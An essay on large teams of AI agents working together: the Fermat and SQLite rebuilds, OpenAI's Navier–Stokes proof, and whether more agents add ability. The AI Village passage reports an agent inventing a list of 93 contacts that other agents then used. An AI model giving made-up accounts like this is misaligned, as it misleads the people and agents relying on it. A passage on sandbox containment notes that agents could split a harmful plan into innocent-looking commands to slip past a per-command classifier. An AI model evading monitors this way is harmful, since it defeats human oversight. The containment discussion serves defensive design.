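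Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days that August. The agents used about six billion output tokens from a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. At an assumed ten tokens a line, it would fill 130 context windows of a million tokens each, so no agent could have held all of it at once.

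Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Its core is a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on:

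1. The final theorem sits at the top.
2. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones that together imply it.
3. An agent that needs work looks up which unproved statements are ready.
4. The agent writes a proof and Lean checks it. The platform then marks the statement as proved for everyone.

No statement can depend on itself, even through a long chain, so the agents can't argue in a circle.

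The graph keeps the state of the project outside any context window, so an agent with a fresh window can see what remains to be done. It also spares agents most of the reading, because an agent needs only the statement of a theorem to use it, not the proof, which averages 440 lines. Parnas wanted programmers to work this way, but ordinary software seldom comes with a guarantee that the hidden code is correct.

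Agents can't use Lean to find out whether a statement is true before trying to prove it, and an agent could spend days on a false one. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, these checks caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent noticed that another's planned proof relied on a false claim, and the second agent checked the claim and dropped the plan. The agents were worse at estimating time. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

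People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, but they sometimes set priorities, and they chose the new platform. The failed attempts are only a rough control for the shared graph, because Anthropic also changed the software that ran the agents, and about 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from those attempts.

This method doesn't seem to need many agents at the same time. If there were 50 agents, they did 550 days of work in total, which one agent with the same graph might have finished in a year and a half. Anthropic's researchers also used Prove2Me with only three personal Claude subscriptions, and in three days the agents formalised the theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

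### One lead and 999 helpers

Anthropic then repeated the Fermat proof with a much larger team. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. They used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier run, and wrote a proof one seventh as long.

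Anthropic also gave them a head start: 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas from the first run. Choosing good milestones is much of the work of dividing a proof, and the agents in the first run had to do it themselves. The savings may therefore come as much from the head start as from the better model or the larger team.

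Under the instructions, the lead agent was to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. But all the agents also shared a database, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, so a helper could either get a task from the lead or claim one. The instructions alone don't show which happened more often.

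The lead can't have directed the work closely. The run lasted about 103,000 seconds, or more than a day, which allowed the lead an average of 103 seconds per helper. The team wrote about 2,000 times as much text as fits in the lead's context window. In Garicano's model, a manager can serve 1,000 workers if the workers solve 99 per cent of their problems themselves, and these helpers must have been at least that independent. The software also helped the lead by sending it 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going.

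Anthropic ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access that could connect only to the Claude model, the shared code and the database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline. Martin writes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents. Agents that divide work could also split a harmful plan into commands that each look innocent. A classifier that checks one command at a time would be in the same position as the reader of the Leeds mail, so the offline monitor would have to compare what different agents did.

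Hardware was another limit. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the full team, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine.

### From a web browser to a database

Early in 2026, Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. They worked for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. In a first version of the system, where all the agents were equals and locked the files they were using, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three because they kept waiting for each other. Cursor then separated planners, which split up the goal, from workers, which wrote the code. Wilson Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser still fell far short of polished software.

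By July 2026 Cursor had redesigned the system and tested it on SQLite, a widely used database program. The agents had to rebuild SQLite from its 835-page manual, without the original code, the tests or the internet. Cursor ran the old and new systems with the same models and time limit, and scored each rebuilt program by the share of millions of database queries it answered correctly. After four hours, the new system's programs scored between 73 and 85 per cent, and the old system's between 11 and 77 per cent. All of the new system's programs later reached 100 per cent.

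Much of the difference came from how often the agents interfered with each other's work. A commit is a saved change to the shared code, and a merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. The first three rows below are from runs with the model Grok 4.5.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
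| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code, Claude Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, Claude Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 | 4,645 |

The old system made 68,000 commits in its first two hours with Grok 4.5, about 70 times as many as the new one. Cursor had to pause the old system because the conflicts kept accelerating, so its higher commit count did not mean it worked better.

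### Duplicated designs and overgrown files

The old system's worst failure was duplicated design. Two planners that had no information about each other would build the same component in different places, and the 54 packages included three for SQL, a language for querying databases. In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves before they delegate, and have to ensure that the same question isn't decided in two branches of the work.

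Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes. They now record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision cites the document. Another agent merges documents that contradict each other.

Files also grew too large, because each agent added a little to a popular file and none was responsible for its total size. In the old Grok 4.5 run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file. Workers can now flag a bloated file, and the system then blocks new changes until an outside agent splits it. Neutral agents also settle merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

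Agents were sometimes too careful to change the core of the program, even when it needed changing. Cursor now lets an agent break the core on purpose and leave a comment explaining why. The compiler, which turns the code into a working program, then reports an error in every part that relied on the old design. An agent that encounters one of these errors finds the comment and adapts its own part.

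This solves a problem that most of the organisations described earlier could not. The agent that makes the change doesn't have to know whom it affects, because the compiler finds every dependent part. When a salesman in Leeds promises a delivery in March, nothing automatically alerts the people in Osaka whom the promise affects.

Cursor made all these changes together, along with a faster system for storing code, several kinds of reviewing agent and a short guide that the agents write for each other. The test therefore shows that better organisation can help a great deal with the same models, but not which change helped most. Lin suspects the reviewing agents contributed a lot.

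The choice of models affected the cost more than the quality. A run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, while one with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as workers cost $1,339. Nearly all of the saving came from the workers, whose cost fell from $9,373 to $411, as Babbage would have predicted. Using Fable 5, a stronger planner than Opus 4.8, made the run substantially more expensive. It used fewer planning tokens, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers did. Composer is Cursor's own model, so the company has a commercial interest in these results.

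### Small contexts or parallel work?

Lin suspects that the system can grow so large mainly because each agent has little in its context window, and less because the agents work in parallel. A lone agent has to remember the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current step at once. Because planners never write code and workers never plan, coding details don't crowd out the plan, and each worker can use its whole window for one narrow job.

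This is plausible and fits the earlier experiments in which models did worse as their input grew. But the SQLite test doesn't support it directly, because the old system also had planners and workers and did much worse. A better test would run the same planners and workers one at a time. If the result were just as good, the small contexts would explain the quality, and parallel work would only save time.

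The size of the job is also a reason for doubt. At 1,500 pages per million tokens, the manual is about 560,000 tokens long. The shortest finished program, at ten tokens a line, is fewer than 50,000. Both would fit in the context window of Opus 4.8. Only the working history (drafts, test results and error messages) would be too long for one agent, and compaction or notes might solve that.

Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, mainly to compare costs, and Lin expects that both did well. But the company graded those runs only informally, so we can't tell whether either matched the team.

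### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

The Fermat and SQLite teams reproduced things that people had already made, while OpenAI's agents solved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

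In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a singularity can occur. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run:

- On 1 September, researchers gave all the open Millennium problems, and some easier ones, to groups of agents running a new internal model. Agents could exchange messages within their group.
- Separate groups worked on different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, some of them trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down.
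- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours.
- The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- They had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on in new instructions.
- On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

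People therefore did much of what a lead agent would do. They chose the problems, assigned the versions, moved agents to the most promising one and arranged for ideas to be shared between groups.

The announcement doesn't describe how the 10,000 agents divided the problem, but its totals roughly indicate how much they communicated. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent about three an hour on average and wrote 48,000 tokens per message. Even at 50 tokens each, the messages would fill 135 context windows of a million tokens, so no agent can have followed the whole discussion.

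Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI did not publish an attempt at the same problem by one agent or by a hundred.

### Where the main idea came from

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published results on closely related problems. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had obtained them with several companies' AI models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had sent its prompt only after word of the pair's work reached the company. OpenAI confirms that rumours led to its effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

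OpenAI's Euler proof covers a fluid with no outside force acting on it, while the pair's includes a force. The Navier–Stokes proof also includes one, and Scientific American reports that it follows a method similar to the pair's. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced it.

Both teams relied heavily on an approach that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain. The two researchers built a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow. The force in each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI teams overcame this last obstacle.

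It was hard, since experts knew about it and had not managed it. But the run is weaker evidence that thousands of agents can find a new way of looking at a problem than the announcement alone suggests, because Martínez-Zoroa began developing the method in his doctoral thesis, and he and Córdoba took it further as a team of two.

### Do more agents add ability or only speed?

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed. They can solve many problems sooner, he writes, but on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink quickly and may stop. His example is OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. However, researchers use tokens for other things too, and experiments also need computing hardware. Naam concedes that there is less experimental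 evidence than he would like, and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusion.

Simple arithmetic shows why returns might shrink. Suppose each agent works separately and has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This comes to 1 per cent for 100 agents, 63 per cent for 10,000 and 86 per cent for 20,000. The second 10,000 agents add much less than the first. If all the agents try the same approach, even the first 10,000 may add little, which is a good reason to instruct them to explore different approaches, as OpenAI did.

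But by the same arithmetic, a large enough group will probably solve a problem that a single agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving, as long as something can pick out the correct answer, as Lean does for proofs.

Agents that share partial results may do better than the formula suggests. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that parallel agents can help with harder tasks as well as finish sooner, and that they perform better when they share what they learn. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AI with general human-level ability may arrive as societies of agents that can do more than any one model. The large runs have not yet confirmed or ruled out this forecast.

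Multiplying each run's number of agents by its length in hours gives a rough comparison of the runs. The figure of 50 for the first Fermat run is an assumption, since Anthropic says only "dozens".

| Run | Agents | Hours | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | 50 | 264 | 13,200 |
| Fermat, repeat | 1,000 | 28.7 | 28,700 |
| Euler equations | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 | 880,000 |

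The Fermat runs fit Naam's view well. Twenty times as many agents proved the same theorem about nine times as fast, even with a better model and a head start.

Navier–Stokes is harder to classify. If 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours, they did about 100 years of work. Naam could call this speed, since one agent might eventually have reached the same result, but the difference between four days and a century is large enough to look like ability. He could also credit the new model, which OpenAI replaced with an even better version during the run. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to run 100 agents with the same model, ideas and total number of tokens.

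Adding agents doesn't always speed up the work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. They worked well while there were many separate tests to pass. But when the remaining task was to compile the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could fix bugs in different files.

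So the returns depend partly on how the work is organised. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar point about research, where progress depends on whichever is scarcer, effort or the means to divide it and combine the results. Cursor's old system had plenty of effort but lacked the means to coordinate it. This is the main weakness in Naam's argument, because poor returns may be due to bad organisation, and the same agents might do better if they were organised well.

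Models may also learn to organise themselves. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he had expected people to design the structure of AI teams and now thinks he was wrong. The November Fermat run partly supports his new view, since the agents received only a two-level hierarchy and general-purpose tools. Cursor's experience supports his earlier view, because its engineers worked out most of the remedies after watching the agents fail.

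### Failures that stay unpublished

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all sell the models or tools they describe, and they choose which runs to report. Suppose a company tries ten ambitious runs, each with a one in five chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent, and readers who hear only about the successes will think the method far more reliable than it is.

The published reports include some signs of failure. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried. More than half went to work other than Navier–Stokes, and most of that work has no announced solution. Cursor planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol for its SQLite test but dropped the model after its runs repeatedly went out of control. We know about these cases because they were part of projects that succeeded, and a project that produced nothing would be less likely to be reported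 at all.

Anyone with a computer can check a published Lean proof, so the companies' interests matter little for the mathematics. They matter more for claims about how the agents found the proof, such as how much people helped and how many attempts came before it.

### When nothing can check the answer

The AI Village, a public experiment that the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, gives agents much vaguer goals. A handful of agents from different companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer. The first four agents had to raise money for charity and collected about $2,000 in a month. Later the agents had to write a story and present it to 100 people in person, but only 23 came to the event, in a San Francisco park. While preparing, the agents wasted hours on a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up.

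In the Fermat project, nobody could have relied on an invented result for long, because the platform marked a theorem as proved only when Lean accepted the proof. The Village had no such check, so the other agents based their work on one agent's mistake.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because those early Village agents were very few and ran on much weaker models. Anthropic's fantasy games, which all turned out badly, are a fairer contrast because larger groups of agents with newer models made them. There too, no automatic test could measure whether a game was fun.

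Running a company involves both kinds of work. A program could easily check that no salesman has promised a part before its test date, but no program could check whether the company should promise the part for March anyway to keep an important customer. It might take a year to find out whether that was the right decision.
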